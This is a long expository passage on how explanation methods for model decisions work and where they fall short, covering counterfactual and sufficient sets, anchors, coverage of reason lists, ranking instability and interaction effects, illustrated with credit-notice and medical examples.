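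Counterfactual sets can stay short even when a model has thousands of factors. In another test by the same researchers, a model predicted whether a person was over 50 from which of 10,822 Facebook pages they had liked. An imaginary advertiser targeted anyone with a probability above 41.1%. One 34-year-old, who had liked 64 pages, scored 42%. The program found five counterfactual sets in a tenth of a second, each containing a single page, such as Paul McCartney or Elvis Presley. SHAP took about three seconds per run, and only Paul McCartney ranked in its top three in all five runs.

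This helps someone who wants to know why they saw the advertisement. But the person was less than one percentage point above the threshold, so removing almost any influential page would have reversed the decision. For someone further above the threshold, more pages would generally have to be removed. Across 500 targeted users, the sets were larger for people who had liked more pages, but remained small compared with the number of likes.

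Short sets can also be unhelpful. For one user, the program's first explanation listed two little-known pages. When the researchers weighted the search toward popular pages, the first explanation listed three, including "American Idol", which a reader was more likely to recognize.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced an approximate kind of sufficient set. An anchor is a rule for which the model almost always makes the same prediction on inputs that satisfy it. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". If a review contains both, the model will very probably classify it as positive, whatever the other words are.

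To test a rule A, the program keeps the parts of the input that the rule mentions and changes the rest at random. For text, it replaces the other words with similar ones. The rule's precision is the share of these altered versions z that get the same prediction as the original x:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95%. A rule's coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet its conditions. A rule with more conditions applies to fewer cases, so the program looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

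The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, the program samples altered inputs until it identifies the most precise candidate rules. It keeps the ten best, so that one bad early choice doesn't spoil the result.

Most anchors say nothing about most other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on three tables of data with three types of model.

| Prediction | Average coverage, logistic regression | Average coverage, boosted trees | Average coverage, neural network |
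|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Rearrest after prison | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Bad loan | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

The neural network had the lowest coverage each time, although it was a small one with two layers of 50 units.

Anchors grow long when a decision is close. For one person, the model put the probability of an income above $50,000 at 57%, and almost any change reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine of the 12 possible conditions, including the person's age, sex, race and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule shows little except that the case is near the boundary, and suggest that LIME may be more useful there. Counterfactual sets tend to be smaller when a decision is close, because a small change is enough to reverse it.

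Anchors are short partly because they allow exceptions. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows how much allowing exceptions can shorten an explanation, using a model in which one factor has a weight of 1,000 and many others have a weight of 1. Guaranteeing the decision requires the heavy factor and any 250 of the others. If the other factors take random values, the heavy factor alone is enough with a probability of at least 99.9999%. The 250 extra factors only rule out a very unlikely coincidence, so most people would accept the one-factor explanation.

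However, the exceptions may be what matters to the reader. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with less than 100% precision are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because the tree could behave in any way within the permitted exceptions. Anchors are informative if the tree's depth is limited or their precision is 100%.

### Provably sufficient sets

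If the factors in a provably sufficient set keep their values, no change to the other factors within a stated range can alter the decision. Let h(x) be the decision for the real case x, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any other factor. A set S is sufficient if h(z) = h(x) for every case z that has the same values as x for the factors in S and differs from x by at most ε in each of the others.

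The set of all factors always passes this test, so a useful explanation must also be small. Researchers distinguish two standards:

- A set is subset-minimal if no factor can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee.
- A set is cardinally minimal if no sufficient set with fewer factors exists.

Most programs aim for the weaker, subset-minimal standard, using a procedure called remove-and-verify:

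1. Start with all the factors in the set.
2. Take out one factor.
3. Use verification software to check whether any permitted change to the factors now outside the set could reverse the decision.
4. If no change could, leave the factor out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining factor.

The program has to go through the factors only once. Any factor it had to put back will still be necessary after it removes others, because removing more factors can only add ways for the decision to change.

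The result can depend on the order in which the program tries to remove factors. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady job and a long credit history. If an applicant has all three and the program starts with the guarantor, it can remove that factor because the other two still guarantee approval. It can't then remove either of those two, so the set is subset-minimal, but the guarantor alone would have been a smaller sufficient set. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) gives a similar example for sets that allow some exceptions, where one order of removal leaves two factors although a single factor would be enough.

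### The majority vote

Some decisions have no short sufficient set, so even a perfect search can't find one. Suppose a model approves an application when more than half of n yes-or-no factors are "yes", where n is odd, and one applicant has "yes" for all of them. Holding (n + 1)/2 factors at "yes" guarantees approval. Holding one fewer doesn't, because all the others could be "no". Every subset-minimal sufficient set therefore has exactly (n + 1)/2 factors.

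| Factors | Members in each smallest set | Number of smallest sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 21 | 11 | 352,716 |
| 101 | 51 | about 2 × 10²⁹ |

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses this function to show that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially. With 21 factors, an accurate set is too long for most readers and is an arbitrary choice from more than 350,000 equally good ones. Two of these sets may share only one factor.

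*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proposes that one sufficient set represents the others well if most of its factors appear in every sufficient set and it leaves out few of the factors that appear in at least one. The unanimous vote fails this test badly because every factor appears in some of the smallest sets but none appears in all of them.

Allowing exceptions shortens the list, but not enough to make it very short. Suppose the factors outside the set are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". With 21 factors, holding four at "yes" leads to approval about 83% of the time. Reaching 95% requires holding seven, and there are 116,280 ways to choose seven of the 21.

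In the unanimous case, counterfactual sets are no shorter than sufficient sets, because at least 11 of the 21 factors would have to change to reverse the approval. If the vote is 11 to 10, changing any one "yes" factor would reverse the decision, so there are 11 counterfactual sets of one factor each. The smallest sufficient set still has 11 members, but there is only one such set, containing all the "yes" factors.

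The majority vote is an extreme case because all its factors have equal weight. If a few had much more weight than the rest, a short set might decide the outcome. The score is a plain sum, so interactions between factors don't cause these long sets.

### Finding the smallest set

A smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a model that adds up separate effects, even when the set is long. Suppose an applicant passes by 3.5 points. Changes within the permitted range could lower the score by at most 4 points for income, 3 for debt, 2 for credit history and 1 for time in the job. If all four could change, the applicant could lose 10 points and fail. Holding income fixed leaves a possible loss of 6, still too much. Holding both income and debt fixed leaves a possible loss of 3, so the applicant still passes and these two factors form a sufficient set.

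Holding the factor with the largest possible loss wasn't enough to decide the outcome, so no other single factor would be enough either. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, for a linear model, adding factors in order of possible loss, largest first, always gives a smallest set that decides the outcome.

The same idea works for a neural additive model, which passes each factor through its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. A program uses verification software to find how far each output could fall, then chooses the factors with the largest possible losses. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), the number of verification queries grows at most linearly with the size of the problem. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), which introduced the method,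 gives a lower figure that grows only logarithmically.

Models lose this advantage when they include interactions between factors. Refaeli and colleagues studied models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which may take several factors as input. They proved that finding a smallest sufficient set for these models is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even when each interaction is limited to a fixed number of factors. The problem is equally hard for neural networks in general.

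A small set of factors decides the outcome if the outcome stays the same for all permitted values of the other factors. Finding such a set is a problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response. A large sudoku is hard to solve but quick to check, whereas here even checking a proposed set is difficult, because the program has to confirm that no permitted combination of the other factors' values changes the outcome. Under standard assumptions, the search needs exponentially many verification queries in the worst case.

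The proof turns a known logic problem into a model of this kind. The problem involves a rule that approves an applicant who meets every condition on at least one of many short lists. The model has one small component for each list, which outputs 1 if the applicant meets all the list's conditions and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the sum of these outputs minus ½, so it is positive exactly when the rule approves the applicant. Finding the fewest facts that guarantee approval under such rules is known to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard, so finding the model's smallest sufficient set must be as well.

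The theorem shows that the problem is this hard even under some fixed limit on how many factors can interact, but it doesn't show that the limit can be as low as two. It also concerns only the worst case, and Refaeli and colleagues found two restrictions that make the search manageable.

One approach restricts the model to factors that interact only within small groups. Two factors belong to the same group if they interact directly or through a chain of other interactions, so factors in different groups have separate effects. The program can then work out the largest possible loss for each combination of factors within a group, and use standard optimization software to find a sufficient set of the smallest possible size. The number of verification queries is again linear.

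The other restriction is a stricter test of sufficiency. If a factor appears in several interactions, the program lets it take a different value in each one. Suppose a free factor appears in two interactions. At one value they contribute −2 and 3, and at the other they contribute 3 and −2. The real total is always 1, so the decision can't change. The stricter test combines the two −2 contributions and gets −4, so it rejects the set. Any set that passes this test is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but there may be a smaller sufficient set that fails it.

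Considering only small groups of interacting factors may be realistic for some data. Refaeli and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on two medical datasets, detected the networks' most important interactions and built additive models from those interactions. The largest groups had only three or four factors, out of eight in one dataset and 13 in the other. The additive models were about three percentage points less accurate than the original networks.

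### How large the smallest sets are

Refaeli and colleagues measured set sizes on nine datasets, using models with small groups and interactions between pairs of factors. They set ε to 0.1, which for continuous factors is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows their average shares converted into numbers of factors.

| Dataset | Factors | Smallest sufficient set | Set from remove-and-verify |
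|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | 31% (6.3) | 66% (13.3) |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 22 | 21% (4.6) | 55% (12.1) |
| Bike Sharing | 12 | 24% (2.8) | 29% (3.5) |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 20% (2.7) | 26% (3.6) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 13 | 20% (2.6) | 32% (4.1) |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 19% (2.5) | 25% (3.2) |
| California Housing | 8 | 16% (1.3) | 17% (1.4) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 9% (0.7) | 12% (0.9) |
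| Breast Cancer | 30 | 2% (0.5) | 2% (0.7) |

The smallest set averages fewer than four factors, the usual number in a US credit notice, on seven of the nine datasets. This supports the view that many individual decisions depend on only a few factors. The two exceptions are the credit datasets, and credit is where such lists are most common. The number of available factors doesn't reliably predict the size of the set, since Breast Cancer has the most factors and the smallest sets. Its average is below one because many of its predictions can't change while the factors stay within their permitted range, even if none is held fixed.

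Individuals vary widely around these averages. For HELOC, the standard deviation is 22% of the factors, slightly more than the average. Four factors are therefore more than enough for some applicants and far too few for others, and applicants can't tell from a notice of fixed length which group they are in.

The last two columns show how much longer a list can be when the program stops at a subset-minimal set. On the credit datasets, remove-and-verify produced lists of 12 or 13 factors when about five or six would have been enough. Trying the least sensitive factors first reduced the German Credit figure to 55% but raised the HELOC figure to 62%. Unfinished searches may explain some of the difference, because runs on these two datasets averaged 50 minutes or more and the limit was an hour.

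For one patient in the Heart Disease data, the smallest set that guaranteed a prediction of no heart disease under the stricter test had five factors, including the type of chest pain and the resting heart tracing. The program proved that no set of four would pass. Remove-and-verify returned eight factors, including four of those five but not the fifth, the patient's thalassemia status. Both sets were sufficient, so a doctor could receive either one as a correct explanation.

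Interactions between factors didn't consistently make the sets longer. Adding interactions between pairs raised the average size from 1.7 to 2.8 factors on Bike Sharing but lowered it from 3.7 to 2.6 on COMPAS. Interactions did slow the search. On Bike Sharing, the average time rose from 4 minutes with pairs to 15 with interactions of up to three factors. With interactions of up to four, the program found a usable set within an hour in only 32% of cases.

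The range over which factors may vary has a much clearer effect on the size of the set. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation is small compared with the changes a loan applicant or patient might ask about. Refaeli and colleagues repeated the Heart Disease test, letting each continuous factor take any value in the range seen in the training data. Under this stricter test, the average set grew from 29% of the factors to 61%, or from about four of the 13 factors to eight. The average set from remove-and-verify, which used the ordinary test, grew similarly, from 27% to 54%.

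## What happens to the list when many factors each matter a little

A short list can leave out most of a decision even when the factors don't interact. In an additive model, each factor contributes separately to the output, so its score is exact once the developer has chosen a baseline. The share of the result that the list omits then depends only on how many factors there are and how evenly they contribute.

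### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the total contribution that a list accounts for. If φ₍₁₎ is the score with the largest absolute size, φ₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, a list of the top k factors out of n has

coverage(k) = ( |φ₍₁₎| + … + |φ₍k₎| ) / ( |φ₍₁₎| + … + |φ₍n₎| )

The formula leaves out the signs of the scores because contributions can cancel. Scores of 3 and −2 have a net effect of 1, and saying that the first factor covers 300% of that effect would make little sense.

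The table shows the coverage of a four-factor list under three patterns. In the middle pattern, the second-largest contribution is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on.

| Factors | All contributions equal | Contributions fall as 1/rank | Each contribution half the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 28% | 94% |

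If contributions fall steeply with rank, a short list stays good however many inputs the model has. If they fall as 1/rank, covering 80% of the total takes six factors when the model has 10, but 224 when it has 1,000.

Another measure doesn't require choosing a list length. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) calculates an effective number of factors, 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ and pᵢ is factor i's share of the total absolute contribution. This number is n when all n factors contribute equally and 1 when only one factor contributes. For the 1/rank pattern, it is about 7 with 10 factors and about 180 with 1,000, but for the halving pattern it stays at about 4.

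### Two refused applicants

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 0, subtracts points for each weakness, and approves anyone who scores at least −1.0. Applicants A and B both score −2.0. A has four weaknesses that each subtract 0.5, and B has forty that each subtract 0.05.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a four-reason notice | 100% | 10% |
| Score after repairing the four listed shortfalls | 0 | −1.8 |
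| Repairs needed for approval | 2 | 20 |
| Smallest sets of repairs that win approval | 6 | about 138 billion |

Both applicants could receive notices in the same format, each with four true reasons. Applicant A can get the loan by fixing any two of hers, while Applicant B can fix all four of his and still be far from approval. His lender could also have picked any of 91,390 equally correct lists of four reasons.

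Each factor missing from B's notice matters so little that correcting a clerical error in one would raise his score by only 0.05. The harm comes from omitting all of them. B was refused because his application is slightly weak almost everywhere, but a list of four "principal reasons" suggests that a few factors were mainly responsible. Adding that the four reasons account for 10% of the shortfall would correct this impression, although it wouldn't tell him what else to repair.

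### How concentrated real scores are

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) found that the top five of 17 inputs in a credit model held 67.4% of the total score, almost exactly the 66% that the 1/rank pattern predicts. Reaching 80% took eight inputs when scores were averaged across applicants, but only six for the median applicant, presumably because applicants differ in their main factors and averaging spreads the total over more inputs. A list of four reasons would therefore leave out a substantial part of a typical decision, but not most of it.

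*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration. On datasets with 8 to 16 factors, the top third of factors held roughly 70% of the total.

Evidence from larger models is less favorable to short lists. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) examined three systems that detect attacks on mobile networks. For each prediction, it counted the factors with positive SHAP scores and used a logic-based tool to find one minimal explanation.

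| Available factors | Factors with positive SHAP scores | Factors in one minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |
| 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |

The number of relevant factors rose with the number available, but less than proportionally. Counting positive scores exaggerates the problem because tiny scores count as much as large ones. The minimal explanations avoid this, but with 478 factors they were still far too long for a notice. The three tasks are different, so something other than the number of inputs may explain part of the increase.

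A small fraction of the factors can also hold most of the total score and still be too many for a short list. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) scored the internal features of a language model and found that the top 100 held 75–85% of the total in most layers. In the first layer, the top 100 held only about 30%.

### Unstable rankings

When many factors share the result, the gaps between their scores tend to be small, and a small error can change their order. Suppose two scores really differ by Δ, and the error in the measured difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of putting them in the wrong order is

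Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.02, two factors that differ by 0.10 almost never swap places, but two that differ by 0.01 do so 31% of the time. Applicant B's shortfalls don't differ at all, so error alone would decide which four reach his notice.

Programs estimate Shapley values by sampling, which is one source of error. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the same neural network and applicant, drawing a new reference group of 100 people each time. The model gave the applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk.

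| Factor | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 |

In this extreme case, two of the five runs had no factor in common among their top three. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three factors appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

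The top factors can also change between runs when a model has few inputs, if their scores are close. In a larger credit dataset with only ten factors, Hwang and colleagues found that the top-ranked factor changed at least once in five runs for 67.7% of people. Using more computation, by increasing the reference group from 100 people to 1,600, cut the share of paired runs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 factors, those sets differed in 78–84% of comparisons, but the test didn't isolate the effect of having more factors.

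Retraining can also change the list, and better estimation can't prevent this. Training usually involves random choices, so training twice in the same way can produce two equally accurate models that use the factors differently. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) repeatedly retrained several types of model with 47 factors and compared their overall rankings. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of factors on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models and 0.38 for a neural network, which corresponds to sharing fewer than three of the five factors. Across different types of model it was 0.44, even though most of the 47 factors barely mattered in any of them.

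A factor that is well ahead of the others usually stays there when the model is retrained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card default, and the same factor came first in 96 of them and second in the other four. The factors in the middle changed rank much more. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studied models that predict students' answers. The top three factors were the same in every run on both datasets, and the fifth changed occasionally on one dataset. Rankings were least stable in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), where neural networks used hundreds of biological measurements. Even the highest-ranked measurements sometimes fell to the middle of the ranking after retraining.

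### Dilution

A list can also miss the most important influence on a decision when that influence is split across several inputs. Suppose an applicant's heavy debt contributes 1.0 to the risk score, but the model records debt through five nearly identical inputs, each contributing 0.2. An unrelated factor, such as a recent change of address, contributes 0.3. A notice with room for one reason would give only the change of address, and one with room for four would add three of the nearly identical debt inputs.

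Some ways of measuring importance make this worse. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, consider two duplicate records of one late payment. A lender can infer just as much about default with either record removed, because the other contains the same information, so a method that removes one factor at a time gives both a value of zero. Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, divide the importance equally between the two records.

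The way a model learns also affects how it divides weight between similar inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares several common types of model. A random forest trains its trees independently, so similar inputs get similar scores, each of which understates the influence they share. Lasso regression tends to keep one input from each correlated group and set the others to zero. Gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, favors whichever input it happens to use first. Lasso and gradient boosting dilute the shared influence less, but which input they favor may be an accident of training.

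### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove that this problem has no complete solution when factors are collinear, meaning that they are correlated and so carry overlapping information. They define three desirable properties of a ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one factor above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
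- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This differs from the completeness of Shapley values, which means that the scores add up to the right total.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two factors in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

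The proof needs only two factors, such as salary and bonus, and two models that score them in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one factor first. Suppose it is salary. A stable ranking must then put salary first for both models, but one model scores bonus higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Starting with bonus leads to the same contradiction.

The result depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever two factors are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favor either one. Any model that relies mainly on salary then has an equally accurate counterpart that relies mainly on bonus. Random training is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed ranking of the two factors is wrong for half of the models.

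Despite the theorem, a lender can rank factors faithfully for the one model that made a decision. "Salary" can be the correct main reason for a refusal even if the bonus would have ranked first in a retrained model. The theorem matters more when people treat the list as a general account of what predicts default, or as advice for an application that a retrained model will score.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of factors with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models.

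| Factors in the dataset | Unstable datasets |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 13 of 14 (93%) |

This is some of the most direct evidence that rankings become less reliable as the number of factors grows, but the test is biased toward that result. Twenty factors form 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a dataset with more factors has many more chances to contain at least one unstable pair. That pair may also rank too low to appear on any list of main factors.

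Correlated factors make a ranking unstable only when they are also about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order in only 2%, because one factor was clearly more important.

Two lending tests show how much this condition matters. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and found that the top reason would vary between models for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants. In real data from Lending Club, they found three groups of correlated factors but no pairs whose order was unstable. For example, an applicant's age contributed about three times as much as the length of their credit history, so retraining didn't reverse the order. The simulation shows what can happen when a model uses several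 similar inputs, but not how often real applicants would be affected.

The proposed solution leaves some factors unranked relative to each other. A developer trains at least 25 models, averages each factor's scores across them, and reports a tie when the remaining difference is too small to trust. In the lending simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable top reason, with some income factors tied in 12.3% of cases. The method requires much more training, and the closest pair of factors in the breast cancer example still changed order about 30% of the time with 25 models. A more serious problem for an applicant is that the average describes what such models tend to do, which may differ from what the lender's actual model did.

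### Disagreement between methods

Different scoring methods can also produce different lists for the same model. The comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. Most looked at the top five to ten factors and said two explanations disagreed if those factors, their order or their directions differed.

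In the comparison, the methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 factors than on a criminal justice dataset with seven. They disagreed even more on a model that classified news articles, where every word is a factor. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words appeared in the same position on both lists.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that a match is less likely with more factors because there are more possible rankings. Two random rankings would agree on the factor in any given position one time in seven with seven factors, but only one time in 20 with 20. Part of the drop in agreement would therefore occur even if the methods were no worse at finding the important factors. The datasets and some of the models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of factors.

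Counting shared factors can also overstate how well two methods agree. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but with only 17 factors to choose from, two random lists of ten would share about six. The two methods agreed much less on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43, too weak to rule out chance.

Some methods disagree because they measure different things. In a linear model, the gradient gives each factor's weight, β. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives βx, which also depends on the applicant's value, x. A factor with a large weight and a value near zero ranks high on the first measure and low on the second, even when there are few factors. Krishna and colleagues consistently found strong disagreement between these two methods. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices built into each method, including the baseline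 and, for some methods, the rule for passing credit back through the layers of a network.

Practitioners have no established way to resolve these differences. In a separate study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or came from people who didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would make the choice of method matter less, but two methods can list the same four factors and still leave out most of what influenced the decision.

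### Grouping related factors

The main remedy for these problems is to combine related factors and report their total. In an additive model, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' scores. The five debt inputs, which scored 0.2 each, become a single reason worth 1.0, which correctly ranks above the change of address at 0.3. If retraining moves all the weight onto one of the five, the total stays at 1.0. Grouping corrects dilution and removes much of the instability from choosing between similar inputs.

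Some factors only make sense as a group. Sudjianto and Burakov combine an applicant's credit card balance, credit limit and utilization, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Changing one of the three while holding the others fixed would create a record that no applicant could have.

Studies of images also suggest that explanation methods agree more when they score larger units. When Krishna and colleagues divided images into patches, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top-ranked patches. When the researchers used individual pixels instead, the rankings from two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001. The two tests compared different methods, so grouping pixels into patches may not account for the whole difference.

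Grouping factors can raise coverage without making a decision easier to change. Suppose applicant B's forty shortfalls fall into five groups of eight, such as payment history and existing debts. Each group contributes 0.4, so a notice listing four groups covers 80% of the total, compared with 10% for a notice listing four individual shortfalls. He still has to fix twenty shortfalls to change the decision, and the notice no longer lists any individual ones.

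A total also hides how much each factor in the group contributed. A high balance might raise an applicant's risk by 0.6 while a high credit limit lowers it by 0.5. The group's total is only 0.1, so the group may not appear on the notice, even though the balance is a serious problem. If the group does appear, the applicant can't tell from the label "revolving credit" whether the lender objected to the balance or the limit, or which figure to check for an error.

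The developer's choice of groups also affects the ranking. If the developer puts ten unrelated weaknesses worth 0.05 each under "financial circumstances", the group totals 0.5 and outranks a single factor worth 0.3. Grouping factors by correlation limits this freedom, but not when the many small factors are unrelated. Totals are also less clear-cut when factors in different groups interact, because the method has to divide the joint effect between the groups.

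Group scores still depend on the baseline. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. The delinquency was her largest disadvantage when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, but revolving credit was the largest when she was compared with those whose delinquency histories were more like hers, who used 27% of their credit on average.

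Reporting both the group and its members can recover some of the lost detail. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving the group's total, naming its members, and stating that their order within the group is unreliable. A lender could also print the applicant's value for each member, so she could check them for mistakes. This makes a notice only slightly longer when a group has three members, but with thirty the list is again too long for most applicants to use.

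## What a list leaves out when factors act together

In an additive model, a full list of attribution scores describes the decision completely, even if it is too long to read. When factors interact, the list is incomplete because each score describes a single factor, while an interaction depends on several together. The list can therefore name every factor and still leave out how the model reached its result.

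### Separate and joint terms

The output for any case can be broken into a sum with one term for each group of factors. As before, let v(S) be the average output when only the factors in S are known. Then

v(S) = Σ w(T), for every group T contained in S

The term w(T) is what the group contributes beyond the terms of the smaller groups inside it. For a pair, this is

w({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

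and for a group of any size it is

w(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S), for every S contained in T

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, proved that they reproduce a neural network's output exactly for all 2ⁿ combinations of known and absent factors. In the lending example, the eight values of v give these terms:

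| Group | Term |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.20 |
| History | 0.05 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 |
| Income and history | 0 |
| Debt and history | 0 |
| All three | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.80** |

The interaction between income and debt contributes as much as debt does by itself. In an additive model, every term for two or more factors would be zero.

### Different models with the same list

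A Shapley value divides each joint term equally among the group's members:

φᵢ = Σ w(T) / |T|, for every group T that contains i

For income, this gives 0.10 + 0.20/2 + 0.05/3 = 0.217, the same score as averaging over all the orders. But nobody can work out the joint terms from the three scores, because many different sets of terms produce the same scores.

The table shows three lenders whose models each add 0.40 to an applicant's risk because of low income and high debt.

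| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income term | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Debt term | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Joint term | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value of debt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fall in risk if only income improves | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

Lender A penalizes the two weaknesses, income and debt, separately. Lender B penalizes only the combination, so fixing either one removes the whole penalty. Lender C applies the full penalty for either one, so fixing just one achieves nothing. All three would send the same notice, listing income and debt as equal reasons that together account for 100% of the result. Butler and colleagues say that such scores can't reveal an interaction by themselves.

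*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores and miss the double negative.

For example, suppose "never" and "fails" each lower the sentiment score by 1 when the other is missing, and the pair has a joint term of +4. Together they raise the score by 2, and each has a Shapley value of −1 + 4/2 = +1. A developer who sees "fails" listed as a positive word might conclude that the model has learned the wrong meaning for it, even though the model handled the phrase correctly. The developer might also expect "fails" to raise the score of other reviews, but it would lower the score of those without "never".

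### Parity

The most extreme case is a function called parity. Suppose a model takes ten yes-or-no factors and returns 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd and 0 if it is even. Every combination of answers is equally common in the reference group, so the baseline is 0.50.

In a case with an output of 1, learning any nine or fewer of the ten answers doesn't help to predict the output, because an odd and an even total remain equally likely. Learning the last answer determines the output. The only non-zero term apart from the baseline is therefore the joint term for all ten factors, which is 0.50. Dividing it equally gives each factor a Shapley value of 0.05.

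An additive model that starts at 0.50 and adds 0.05 for each factor would have the same scores. The table compares the two models' average outputs as more factors become known.

| Known factors | Parity | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Coverage is a good measure of what a list explains only if the factors act separately. A list of nine factors has 90% coverage for both the additive model and parity. Knowing those nine gets you close to the additive model's prediction, but for parity the odds are still 50/50, the same as with no factors known.

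The full list of ten isn't much better. Each factor scores 0.05 whether its answer is "yes" or "no", so a reader learns from the scores only that the output is 1. Changing any single answer reverses the output, and changing a second one reverses it back, but the scores make each factor look minor.

No lender would use parity, and real models fall somewhere between the two columns. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to measure where a model falls. The method includes or leaves out factors at random, finds the sum of individual effects that best fits the outputs, and calculates the share of the variation that this sum fails to explain. It then adds terms for pairs of factors and measures how much of the unexplained variation they account for. The paper applies this to features inside language models, but the calculation works for any set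 of factors.

Suppose each factor has a 50% chance of being known. Individual effects then leave 99% of the variation unexplained for parity, but only 8% for the lending example. Pairs of factors account for almost all of that 8%.

### The number of possible interactions

The obvious remedy is to report the joint terms as well, but there are a great many of them.

| Inputs | Pairs | Triples | Groups of any size |
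|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
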